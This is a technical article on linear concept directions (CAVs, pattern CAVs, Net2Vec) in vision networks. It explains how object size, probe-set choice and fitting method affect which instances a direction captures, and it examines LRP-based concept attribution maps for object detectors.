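# How object size, orientation and context limit linear concept directions in vision networks

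## Concept directions and how they are fitted

Concept-based interpretability research tries to describe what happens inside a neural network in everyday words, such as "wheel", "stripes" or "grass". Its usual tool is the concept direction, a list of numbers that represents one concept in one network. Researchers fit the direction from labelled example images, then use it to test whether the network has learned the concept and whether a given decision depended on it.

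An object detector that finds cars, bicycles and people in photographs has no output for "wheel", but its detections should depend partly on wheels. A tester collects images with and without wheels, fits one vector to them and measures how strongly new images register on that vector. Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*. They concluded that the vector represented only some wheels, such as the medium-sized wheel of a bicycle seen from the side, and that small wheels on an aircraft or an office chair might hardly register. The cause could be the way they fitted the vector, or the assumption that a single direction can represent every wheel.

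Three of the four researchers worked at Continental, a supplier to the car industry, and the safety testing of driving perception has prompted much of the work on this problem. A supplier has to give reasons for believing that a detector will work on the road. The number of correct detections on test images is only part of that case, because it doesn't show whether the detector found bicycles by their wheels or by the cycle lane underneath. A concept test could show which, if the vector covers wheels in general. If it covers only bicycle wheels seen from the side, the tester will wrongly conclude that the detector ignores wheels in the unusual views that worry safety engineers most.

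### Activation maps and the linear claim

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces one number at every position. The numbers from one filter make up a channel. A layer's activation map is its whole output for one image, a grid of positions that each hold a vector with one number per channel. VGG16, a network that many detectors use as their front end, has a 14 by 14 grid and 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, so that layer's map holds 100,352 numbers.

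Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued in *Net2Vec* that at least some concepts must be spread over several channels, because a layer has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complex scene. They tested this on AlexNet, an early image classifier, by comparing the best single channel for each concept with a weighted combination of all the channels. In the last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7 per cent of concepts when the task was to outline the concept, and for 88.1 per cent when the task was to say whether the image contained it.

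A weighted combination of channels defines a direction in activation space. The sum of each channel's value times its weight measures how far the activation lies along that direction. Everything that follows depends on the claim that networks represent concepts as such directions, called the linear representation claim. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, stated it as a linear map from the space of activations to a space of human concepts. They drew on earlier work in which simple linear classifiers recovered concepts from hidden layers.

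The claim that a concept has a linear direction can take a weak or a strong form. In the weak form, activations with the concept score higher along some direction than activations without it, but those with the concept may otherwise differ from each other by any amount. In the strong form, adding the concept to an image moves the activation by roughly the same vector every time. If the strong form held for wheels, a wheel's size and orientation would change little except how far the activation moves. Methods for fitting a direction rely on different forms of the claim, though their users rarely state which.

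### Three ways to fit a direction

Every method starts from a probe set of labelled images. A common source is Broden, which has more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and materials to object parts, and pixel-level outlines for over half of them. COCO (Common Objects in Context) contains everyday scenes with outlines of objects from 80 classes, and many detectors are trained on it. Motzkus and colleagues probed detectors trained on COCO with concepts from Broden. In the formulas below, $a(x)$ is the activation of image $x$ at the chosen layer and $t$ is its label, +1 if the image contains the concept and −1 if it does not.

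Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV. They gather images of the concept (30 were enough in some of their experiments) and a set of random images, train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and take the vector perpendicular to the boundary. Most users choose a support vector machine as the classifier, which in its basic form solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_i\,\bigl(w\cdot a(x_i)+b\bigr)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every image } i.$$

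The CAV is $w$, chosen to make the gap between the two sets as wide as possible. In practice, the fit allows some images to fall on the wrong side. Because the fit aims only to separate the sets, the CAV requires only the weak form of the linear claim.

With 100,352 numbers per image and only a few dozen images, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random. Kim and colleagues warned that a random set of images still yields a CAV, so they refitted the vector, typically 500 times, against fresh random images and discarded it unless the results consistently differed from chance. Motzkus and colleagues kept only concepts whose CAV classified images with an accuracy above 85 per cent. "Wheel" passed this test, but a high average accuracy guarantees little about any particular kind of wheel.

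The pattern CAV turns the regression round. A classifier predicts the label from the activation, whereas Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, predict the activation from the label. They assume $a(x)\approx t\,h+b$ and find the vector $h$ that leaves the smallest squared error, which gives

$$h=\frac{\operatorname{cov}\bigl(a(x),t\bigr)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}.$$

With yes-or-no labels, this reduces, up to a constant factor, to the mean activation of the images with the concept minus the mean activation of the images without it. The method assumes the strong form of the linear claim, because it uses one $h$ for every instance. When instances differ, $h$ is the average of their separate shifts, weighted by how often each kind occurs in the probe set. For example, if most of the wheels in the probe set are side-on bicycle wheels, $h$ will lean towards those.

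Net2Vec, the method of Fong and Vedaldi, needs more expensive labels. For each image it requires a mask, an outline that marks which pixels belong to the concept. At grid position $(i,j)$ the predicted mask is

$$M_{ij}=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}\bigl[a_{ijk}>T_k\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $k$ runs over the channels, $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1, and the bracket equals 1 if channel $k$ exceeds its threshold $T_k$ and 0 otherwise. The threshold lets through only the highest 0.5 per cent of each channel's activations over all images and positions. In a layer with 256 channels, then, only about one channel is switched on at an average position. Motzkus and colleagues kept the size of the activations above the threshold instead of replacing it with 1.

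Training adjusts the weights so that the predicted mask matches the true one pixel by pixel. Most pixels in most images don't show the concept, so Fong and Vedaldi weight the errors by the concept's average area. For a concept that covers 5 per cent of the image on average, a mistake on a concept pixel counts 19 times as much as one on a background pixel. This corrects the imbalance between concept and background but not the one between large and small instances of the concept. A wheel that fills half the frame still contributes far more pixels to the training than a wheel in the distance.

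The usual score for a mask is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted mask $M$ and the true mask $L$ overlap divided by the area that the two cover together:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}.$$

Intersection over union runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The score for a set of images depends on how they are combined. Suppose one image has a wheel of 10,000 pixels, which the mask covers exactly, and another has a wheel of 100 pixels, which it misses. Dividing the total overlap by the total union gives 0.99, while averaging the two images' scores gives 0.5. Fong and Vedaldi used the pooled version as their main score and also computed the per-image version. Many images scored exactly zero with the best single channel for a concept, which the pooled score did not show.

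### Classifier weights and the concept's signal

When the data contain other variation that a classifier can cancel out, the classifier's weights do not describe the concept, and a large weight on a channel need not mean that the concept shows up there. In a simple example with two channels, a wheel raises channel 1 by one unit and leaves channel 2 unchanged, while gravel in the picture raises both channels by two.

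| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 minus channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wheel, smooth road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No wheel, gravel | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wheel, smooth road | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel, gravel | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Channel 1 alone sorts these images badly, because gravel without a wheel scores 2 and a wheel on a smooth road scores 1. Subtracting channel 2 removes the effect of gravel and separates the images perfectly. A support vector machine fitted to these four points learns this subtraction, with weights along (1, −1). But a wheel changes only channel 1, so the difference of the class means is (1, 0), and the classifier's weights are at 45 degrees to it.

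Pahde and colleagues worked this out for a distracting signal at any angle $\tau$, with some undirected noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on top. In their setting the concept again lies along channel 1, and the weight vector that keeps the scores steadiest gives channel 2 a weight of

$$-\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}$$

for every unit of weight on channel 1. They proved that logistic regression, another common classifier, prefers this vector in expectation to the true direction. For a distractor at 45 degrees and a noise variance of 0.1, the weights end up about 40 degrees off the concept. Raise the noise variance to 1 and the error shrinks to about 18 degrees, since there is then less to gain from cancelling the distractor. Units matter as well. If one channel's values grow by a factor of 1,000, its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks by the same factor, while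 the corresponding entry of the pattern CAV grows with the channel.

Testing whether real networks behave like the two-channel example requires knowing the true direction. Pahde and colleagues obtained it by subtracting the activations of paired images that differ only in the concept. They added a timestamp to skin-lesion photographs, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and swapped single parts, such as a beak or a wing, in synthetic pictures of birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern CAV lay closer to the true direction than the CAV from a support vector machine. The support vector machine's CAV was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Both results match the two-channel example.

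The misalignment also affected TCAV scores, which Kim and colleagues designed CAVs to produce. A TCAV score is the share of images for which a small step along the concept direction raises the network's score for a class. A score of one half means the concept has no consistent influence. On the bird images, where Pahde and colleagues had left a single part as the only valid cue to each class, pattern CAVs gave the most extreme possible score in VGG16 and the more compact EfficientNet-B0. The CAVs understated the dependence in both networks, although most of them classified unseen images with over 90 per cent accuracy. In ResNet18, every method reached the extreme score.

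A further experiment used the directions to make a network unlearn the timestamp, by penalising its sensitivity along them. Before retraining, VGG16 classified 28 per cent of lesions correctly when every test image carried the timestamp. Retraining with the best of four classifier-based CAVs raised this to 37 per cent. Retraining with the pattern CAV raised it to 69 per cent, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points. The pattern CAV had only a slight advantage in ResNet50 (71 against 69 per cent) and a vision transformer (73 against 72 per cent). There is a good case for the pattern CAV as an estimate of direction, but its practical benefit varies a lot between networks.

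This applies only partly to wheels, for two reasons. First, a timestamp or a change in brightness varies much less from image to image than a wheel does, so it is easier to find a single true direction for it. Second, Pahde and colleagues say that classifier-based CAVs may be the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present in a given image, which is close to what a tester does when checking which wheels register.

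The two kinds of vector are also closer than the argument suggests. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, studied CAVs from ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. As the penalty grows, the correlations between channels drop out of the solution. With equal numbers of concept and non-concept images, the ridge CAV then approaches half the pattern CAV, so their directions converge. The penalty strength, which many users leave at its default, can therefore determine how strongly a CAV cancels distractors.

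### From a full map to one weight per channel

Kim and colleagues flatten the activation map into one vector before training the classifier. For the VGG16 layer described above, the resulting CAV has 100,352 weights, one for each channel at each position. The classifier therefore applies different weights to a wheel at the bottom left than to the same wheel at the top right, and it has to learn to recognize the wheel at each position separately.

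Motzkus and colleagues instead averaged over the positions and kept one weight per channel for the CAV and the pattern CAV, mainly to save computation. This also makes them comparable to Net2Vec, which already has one weight per channel. One can average either the activations before fitting or the weights afterwards. Both orders give the same pattern CAV, because it is a difference of means. A classifier trained on averaged activations, however, will generally have different weights, because averaging removes the spatial layout before training.

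Averaging over positions discards an object's location. It also discards the arrangement of the object's parts, so a hub inside a rim and a hub beside a rim can give the same average. The average still reflects the object's size, but mixes it with the strength of the response. If a wheel produces the same response at every position it covers, one that covers 4 of the 196 positions shifts the average about a twelfth as far as one that covers 49. The classifier therefore cannot distinguish a small wheel with a strong response from a large wheel with a weak one. In return, the vector applies anywhere in the image, so a tester can compute its score at each position to see where the concept registers.

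A concept's direction depends on how it is fitted. Fong and Vedaldi fitted one set of weights to masks and another on averaged activations to predict whether the concept occurred anywhere in the image, using the same network, layer and dataset for both. They then found each concept's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. With the mask-trained weights, the nearest neighbour of "wheel" was "bicycle", at 0.86. With the weights from averaged activations, it was "headlight", at 0.66, followed by "car", at 0.53. The mask-trained direction resembles those of other things with prominent wheels, while the direction from averaged activations also reflects what tends to appear in the same photograph.

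### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

CAVs (2017) and Net2Vec (2018) are both still in use. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025) closely follows the original CAV procedure, with 20 pairs of example sets for each concept and 45 images in each set. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), which fits a separate vector to each image, uses Net2Vec as a baseline, along with a version restricted to 16 channels. Fong and Vedaldi had found that outlines of whole objects stopped improving at about that number.

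Newer variants mostly simplify the fit. FastCAV, which Schnoor and colleagues analyse alongside the pattern CAV, subtracts the mean activation of all the images from that of the concept images. When the concept and non-concept sets are the same size, the result is exactly half the pattern CAV. The two directions are then identical, so any difference in results must have another cause.

The choice of non-concept images may matter more than the choice of formula, though it has had less attention. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a CAV can depend strongly on these images, which users tend to pick rather arbitrarily, and show that an adversary can push TCAV scores up or down by manipulating the vector. If all the images without wheels show beaches and kitchens, the vector for "wheel" can succeed by detecting roads instead of wheels. In the gastrointestinal study, the researchers guarded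 against this kind of problem. Their concepts were polyps and surgical instruments, which often appear together, so for the polyp vector they put instruments into 20 of the images with polyps and 20 of those without.

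## What it means for a direction to capture an instance

Motzkus and colleagues kept their wheel vector because it classified images with over 85 per cent accuracy. If half of the test images show wheels, a vector can miss 30 per cent of those images and still reach 85 per cent accuracy, provided it makes no mistakes on the other half. To find out which wheels it misses, a tester needs a definition of capture that applies to individual wheels.

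Let $v$ be the concept direction and $s(x)=v\cdot a(x)$ the score of instance $x$, where $a(x)$ is either the averaged activation of the image or the vector at one position on the wheel. The score has no natural unit, so it only means something next to the scores of activations without the concept. The direction captures the instance if its score is clearly above theirs. One way to make "clearly" precise is the share of non-concept activations that the instance outscores,

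$$r(x)=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n\in N}\mathbb{1}\bigl[s(n)<s(x)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of non-concept activations. A tester who requires $r(x)\ge 0.95$ accepts that one non-concept activation in twenty may score as high as the wheel.

Many researchers set a fixed threshold on the score instead. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) places it halfway between the average scores of images with and without the concept, which gave the paper's pattern CAVs their highest accuracy. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), a study of transformers, looks for reliable evidence in the upper tail of the scores and uses one threshold per concept for all images. Fewer instances count as captured if the threshold is stricter or the comparison set is harder, since a wheel that scores higher than every kitchen may not score higher than a round road sign.

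A direction captures any instance that scores above the threshold, no matter how far above. If one wheel scores ten times as high as another, the direction may still capture both, so large differences in score don't necessarily mean that the direction misses some wheels.

Averaging $r(x)$ over all instances gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), a common measure of how well a direction separates two sets. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as this kind of average over pairs. An AUC of 0.92 can mean that every wheel outscores 92 per cent of the background, or that nine wheels in ten outscore all of it and the tenth outscores only 20 per cent.

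### Information, readout and use

When a wheel scores low, it is tempting to conclude that the network failed to detect it. That conclusion runs together three separate claims:

- The layer holds information about the wheel, so that some rule, however complicated, could tell its activation from background.
- The fitted direction reads that information out. This is capture.
- The network uses the information, so that its output would change if the information did.

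The layer must contain information about an instance for a direction to read it out or for the network to use it. But the layer can contain that information without either happening, and either can happen without the other.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that a vision transformer does not always use the information that can be read from its internal vectors, and that the information it uses cannot always be read from them. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps one vector, called a token, for each patch and one for the whole image. They trained theirs on synthetic pictures of one to ten black shapes until it counted them perfectly. To test readout, they fitted linear classifiers that predicted the count from a single token. To test use, they copied tokens from one image's run into another's and checked whether the answer changed.

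In the middle layers, Huang and Chang changed the model's answer from 1 to 2 by replacing the object's token in a one-object image with the same object's token from a two-object image. In the final layers, swapping these tokens did not change the answer, even though the classifiers predicted the count from one object's token with over 90 per cent accuracy, much better than in the middle layers. The pattern held across the 20 image pairs they tried, but this is one small model on an artificial task.

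Other work also cautions that a network may not use a concept that can be detected in its activations. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites experiments in which removing a property from a network's activations often left its predictions unchanged, and warns that measuring a concept's importance by classifier accuracy produces false positives. For this reason, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives each concept a decoding direction, which detects the concept, and an encoding direction, which describes how the prediction changes when the concept's presence varies.

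A low score does not prove that the information is absent, though *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, lists absence among the usual interpretations of poor classifier performance. That interpretation is especially weak for a single wheel, because a different direction in the same layer might capture the wheel.

### A fit that misses every small wheel

Suppose a layer has two channels. Large wheels produce the activation (3, 0), small wheels (0, 1) and background (0.5, 0.5). If 90 per cent of the wheels in the probe set are large, the mean wheel activation is (2.7, 0.1), and subtracting the background activation gives a pattern CAV of (2.2, −0.4).

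| Instance | Activation | Score along (2.2, −0.4) | Score along (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large wheel | (3, 0) | 6.6 | 3 |
| Small wheel | (0, 1) | −0.4 | 3 |
| Background | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.9 | 2 |

The mean score along the pattern CAV is 5.9 for wheels and 0.9 for background, so the midpoint threshold is 3.4. All the large wheels score above it, and all the background and small wheels score below it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on wheels and on background, is 95 per cent. Lowering the threshold wouldn't separate the small wheels from the background, because they score below it.

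The direction (1, 3) gives both kinds of wheel a score of 3 and the background a score of 2, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the wheels from the background. A single direction can therefore read the information from the layer, and the failure came from how the direction was fitted.

Balancing the probe set does not solve the problem. With equal numbers of large and small wheels, the pattern CAV becomes (1, 0), and small wheels still score 0 against 0.5 for the background. The difference of means puts both kinds above the background only when large wheels make up between about 19 and 25 per cent of the total. At exactly 20 per cent, it points along (1, 3). A support vector machine that allows no errors finds (1, 3) whatever the proportions, because only the points nearest the boundary determine its solution. Unpenalised logistic regression trained with ordinary gradient descent converges to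 the same direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observed that other optimisers, such as Adam, produce noticeably different vectors.

Real activations are noisy, which makes the remedy less attractive. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is added to each channel, (1, 3) classifies only about 70 per cent of each group correctly, because small wheels and background lie so close together. The pattern CAV stays at 95 per cent. A researcher who chooses the more accurate direction will therefore choose the pattern CAV, which misses every small wheel.

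### When no direction can capture both

If the background is instead at (1.5, 0.5), midway between the two kinds of wheel, its score along any direction is the average of the two wheel scores, because scores are linear. An average can't be lower than both of the numbers it comes from, so along every direction at least one kind of wheel scores no higher than the background. This is a failure of linearity, and no choice of probe set or fitting method can fix it.

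The layer still contains the information needed to find every wheel. Channel 1 is 3 for a large wheel, 0 for a small one and 1.5 for background, so the rule "channel 1 is far from 1.5" works. A different direction also captures each kind of wheel, but a concept made up of several clusters can need a richer representation than one vector.

A tester can't distinguish this case from the fitting failure by accuracy. With the background moved, the pattern CAV is (1.2, −0.4), large wheels score 3.6, small wheels −0.4 and background 1.6, and the midpoint threshold is 2.4. Again, all the large wheels score above the threshold, all the small ones score below it, and balanced accuracy is 95 per cent. To distinguish the two cases, the tester has to look for a single direction that captures both large and small wheels, for instance by refitting with extra weight on the small ones, and then check it on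 new images.

Success on the training images alone would be weak evidence that a direction captures a concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted vectors for 148 object concepts in ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without. Every concept was perfectly separable on the training images, but average accuracy on new images was about 81 per cent.

### From accuracy to representation

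Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe it as a widespread assumption that high accuracy shows that a CAV faithfully represents its concept. Written out in full, the inference needs five premises:

1. The direction classifies held-out images, which played no part in the fit, with high accuracy. The wheel example satisfies this, at 95 per cent.
2. A direction with high accuracy captures every common kind of instance. The example breaks the inference at this point, because accuracy counts each kind of wheel in proportion to its frequency and only one wheel in ten is small.
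3. The held-out images contain the same mix of instances as the images on which the tester will rely. If half of the wheels on a real road are small, the same vector and threshold give a balanced accuracy of 75 per cent.
4. The direction responds to the concept and not to something that usually accompanies it. The example contains no such companion, but misaligned vectors can come close to normal accuracy on real photographs.
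5. The network uses what the direction reads. The example leaves this open, since it specifies activations and no output.

When a layer lacks linearly available information about a concept for only a minority of instances, as with the background at (1.5, 0.5), accuracy stays high, which hides the problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that if a layer lacks this information, accuracy will be poor and the problem easy to detect. That is right when the information is missing for the concept as a whole.

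A better test measures accuracy separately for each group of instances and uses the lowest result as the direction's score. In both versions of the example, that score is zero. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used a simplified version of this test with changed backgrounds, and noted that the groups could differ in some other way instead. Object size would be an obvious choice, but testing rare groups takes many more images than testers usually collect. Yan and colleagues give an error bound for recall, the share of concept images that a detector finds. With 100 wheels, the measured recall is within about 14 percentage points of the true value, at 95 per cent confidence. If only 10 of those wheels are small, the margin for small wheels is 43 points.

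### How much the choice of probe set matters

In the wheel example, the mix of sizes in the probe set determined the direction. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of probe set matters in a real network. They applied the same explanation methods to a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once using ADE20k (19,733 labelled images) and once using Pascal (10,103). Both probe sets are parts of Broden.

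For each of 32 concepts that appeared in at least 1 per cent of the images, logistic regression on the network's penultimate layer produced one concept activation vector from ADE20k and another from Pascal. The vectors separated their concepts well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.087, which puts them about 85 degrees apart. The vectors for "ceiling" were the most similar, at 0.267. Those for "sofa" had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.91, but their similarity was slightly negative.

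Other explanations also changed with the dataset. Network Dissection labels each channel with the concept whose masks it matches best, and Ramaswamy and colleagues applied it to 123 channels that responded strongly on both datasets. They count 60 channels with very different labels in the main text and 69 in the supplement. One channel was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both concepts, so channels with two meanings explain few of the disagreements. Ramaswamy and colleagues also explained whole classes with weighted lists of concepts. The explanation for hockey arenas relied on grandstands, goals and ice rinks with one dataset, and on playthings and roads with the other.

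They suspected that the datasets' contents were responsible. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, whereas ADE20k's show whole bedrooms, so the same object appears at different sizes and in different surroundings. Such differences could be enough to change the vector. In the original wheel example, probe sets with 90 per cent and 20 per cent large wheels give vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.14, although the network and the concept are the same.

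But a low cosine similarity does not show that either vector misses particular instances. Classifier weights also reflect background variation that the fit cancelled out, and two quite different vectors can rank the same images similarly. The AUCs describe each vector on its own dataset, so testing the ADE20k vector on Pascal's sofas would have shown more about whether it captures them. The study also tested each method on only one network, a small one by today's standards.

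Part of the disagreement might be sampling noise, which a larger probe set reduces. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a CAV is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random images used in the fit. But adding images doesn't correct a mix that is wrong for the purpose; if 90 per cent of the wheels are large, even a million of them still give (2.2, −0.4).

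Newer comparisons find more agreement in some cases, though none repeats the 2022 design. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) compared vectors fitted on two collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert. After averaging over several fits, the similarity was about 0.97 within each collection and 0.41 between them. The 0.41 is far above chance, and the study presents it as evidence that the vectors generalise. But the drop from 0.97 is too large to be sampling noise, so most of it must come from differences between the collections.

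*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) made a similar comparison in models that process both images and text. Vectors for the same concept from different test data were generally more alike than vectors for different concepts. Agreement was weakest for object orientation, where similarity never exceeded 0.20 in any model.

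## Attribution maps that follow a concept direction

A concept direction can show that a layer holds information about wheels, but a safety tester also wants to know whether the detector used a particular wheel to find a particular bicycle. Attribution methods are meant to show this by dividing a network's output among the image's pixels to produce a heat map. An ordinary map for "bicycle" may colour the frame, saddle and wheels alike. In July 2024, Motzkus and colleagues presented a way to restrict such a map to one concept. They call it global-to-local concept attribution because it applies a direction fitted to a whole dataset to the processing of a single image. Their conclusion about wheels comes from these maps, so its strength depends on how the maps work.

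### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues proposed in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP treats the network's score for a class as a quantity of relevance and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ its contribution to that unit. Unit $i$ then receives the relevance

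$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj}}\,R_j .$$

Each unit passes its relevance down to the units below in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose three units contribute 8, 4 and −2 to a class score of 10. Those are also their relevances, and the negative sign marks evidence against the class. The total stays at 10 in every layer, a property called relevance conservation, so the pixel relevances add up to the class score.

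Conservation alone doesn't make a map meaningful. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which each unit's share depends on the absolute size of its contribution. Under that rule, the three units in the case above would receive 5.7, 2.9 and 1.4. These still add up to 10, but the unit that lowered the score looks like evidence for the class. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, so two correct LRP maps of the same decision can differ.

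In the upper layers of the detector, Motzkus and colleagues use the ε-rule, which adds a small number of the same sign to the denominator to keep it away from zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to classifiers of tissue images, sets this number to 1. With that value, the three units receive 7.3, 3.6 and −1.8, and about a tenth of the relevance disappears. In the convolutional layers below, Motzkus and colleagues use the α1β0-rule, which counts only positive contributions and would give the three units 6.7, 3.3 and 0. Because this rule cannot turn positive relevance into negative relevance, any negative values in the pixel map must come from the upper layers or from the projection onto the concept direction.

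They took this combination from work on image classifiers because there was no established practice for detectors. They did the computation with Zennit, a toolkit that Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) describe in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*.

A detector also has far more outputs than a classifier. It proposes many candidate boxes, each with a probability for every class, and then discards boxes that overlap a better one. Motzkus and colleagues explain the class probabilities and ignore the box coordinates. A tester can start the backward pass from a single detection, a selection of detected objects, or all the positive outputs at once. The last option shows whether wheels matter anywhere in the processing of the image. Motzkus and colleagues set negative outputs to zero in that case, because negative relevance could otherwise mask the concept's positive relevance.

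### Projecting relevance onto the direction

Global-to-local concept attribution interrupts the backward pass at the layer where the concept direction lives:

1. Fit a direction $v$ for the concept at the chosen layer, as a CAV, a pattern CAV or a Net2Vec vector.
2. Run the detector on an image and propagate relevance from the chosen output back to that layer.
3. Project the relevance onto $v$.
4. Propagate the projected relevance down to the pixels with the usual LRP rules.

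Motzkus and colleagues write step 3 as $R_{CAV}=R\cdot v$, where $R$ is the relevance at the layer. A dot product would give a single number, but step 4 needs one number for each channel. The formula could mean that each channel's relevance is multiplied by that channel's weight in $v$, or it could mean an orthogonal projection, $(R\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. They describe relevance as "linearly projected in the direction of the concept", which suggests the orthogonal projection.

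The appendix does not settle which reading of the formula is right. It compares the method with an earlier one from *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), which follows the relevance that passes through chosen channels. Motzkus and colleagues treat the earlier method as the special case in which $v$ has a weight of 1 on one channel and 0 on all others, and both readings reduce to that case. Their paper also gives no link to code.

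The choice makes little difference in the wheel example, where large wheels activate only channel 1 and small wheels only channel 2. The pattern CAV from the probe set with 90 per cent large wheels has unit direction (0.984, −0.179). Suppose the detector relied on one large wheel, with relevance (0.6, 0), and one small wheel, with relevance (0, 0.3).

| Instance | Relevance | Dot product with the direction | Channel-by-channel product | Orthogonal projection |
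|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large wheel | (0.6, 0) | 0.59 | (0.59, 0) | (0.58, −0.11) |
| Small wheel | (0, 0.3) | −0.05 | (0, −0.05) | (−0.05, 0.01) |

The small wheel supplied a third of the relevance but nearly disappears from the map under either reading. The orthogonal projection also assigns −0.11 to channel 2 at the large wheel, where that channel was inactive. LRP would propagate this value to the pixels.

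The projection breaks relevance conservation, so the pixel values are no longer shares of the class score. The two wheels had a total relevance of 0.9, of which 0.54 remains after the channel-by-channel product and 0.43 after the orthogonal projection. Motzkus and colleagues consider this loss reasonable because the projection is meant to filter out whatever is unrelated to the concept.

The projection also makes the signs harder to interpret. If channel 2 had counted against the detection, with a relevance of −0.3, the dot product with the direction would be +0.05. Motzkus and colleagues colour positive values red and describe red as evidence for the class, but a positive value after the projection isn't always evidence for the class.

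A direction that captures both wheels, such as (1, 3), doesn't fix the map either. Scaled to length 1, this direction is (0.316, 0.949), and the dot products are 0.19 for the large wheel and 0.28 for the small one. The small wheel now appears brighter, although the detector relied on it half as much as on the large one. The relative brightness of two wheels therefore depends on both the detector's reliance on each wheel and the direction's weights on the channels involved.

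### Where the maps place a concept

Motzkus and colleagues tested the method on two detectors, an SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector) built on VGG and a Faster R-CNN built on ResNet, neither of which had been trained on Broden. They chose at random among Broden's part concepts, favouring those with many validation images and including both object parts, such as eyes and wheels, and things not attached to an object, such as clouds and water. They also required a CAV accuracy above 85 per cent, so the results apply to concepts that a linear direction already separates well.

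In the SSD, ordinary LRP highlighted whole objects, while the map for "wheel" concentrated on the wheels. CAV and Net2Vec maps depended heavily on the layer but were the most precise in the right one. Pattern CAV maps changed little from layer to layer but spread onto other parts of the object and the background. The researchers judged the maps by eye, using at least ten images for each of at least ten concepts and criteria such as how clearly the concept stood out. *GCAV* also treats inconsistency between layers as a problem for concept vectors and combines information from several layers to reduce it.

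To put a number on localisation, Motzkus and colleagues divided the positive relevance inside the concept's mask by all the positive relevance in the map:

$$\mu_c=\frac{CR^{+}_{\text{in}}}{CR^{+}_{\text{total}}}.$$

The score depends on the size of the object. A map that spreads relevance evenly over the image scores 0.02 for a wheel that covers 2 per cent of the image and 0.4 for one that covers 40 per cent. A score of 0.3 is therefore much better than an even map's score for the small wheel, but worse for the large one. Averaging scores over objects of different sizes hides this difference.

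They measured localisation for "ear", "eye", "plant" and "wheel" in the SSD, and for "eye" and "wheel" in the Faster R-CNN. At its best layer, Net2Vec scored highest for most concepts, which did not surprise them because it learns from masks. Pattern CAVs scored much lower in most layers but did best on "plant", for which the other two methods failed to find a good direction.

For Net2Vec, whose training score is the overlap with the true mask, a better score went with better localisation. Classification accuracy for CAVs showed no relationship with localisation. The 85 per cent rule is therefore a weaker safeguard, because a CAV can pass it and still produce a map that highlights something other than the concept.

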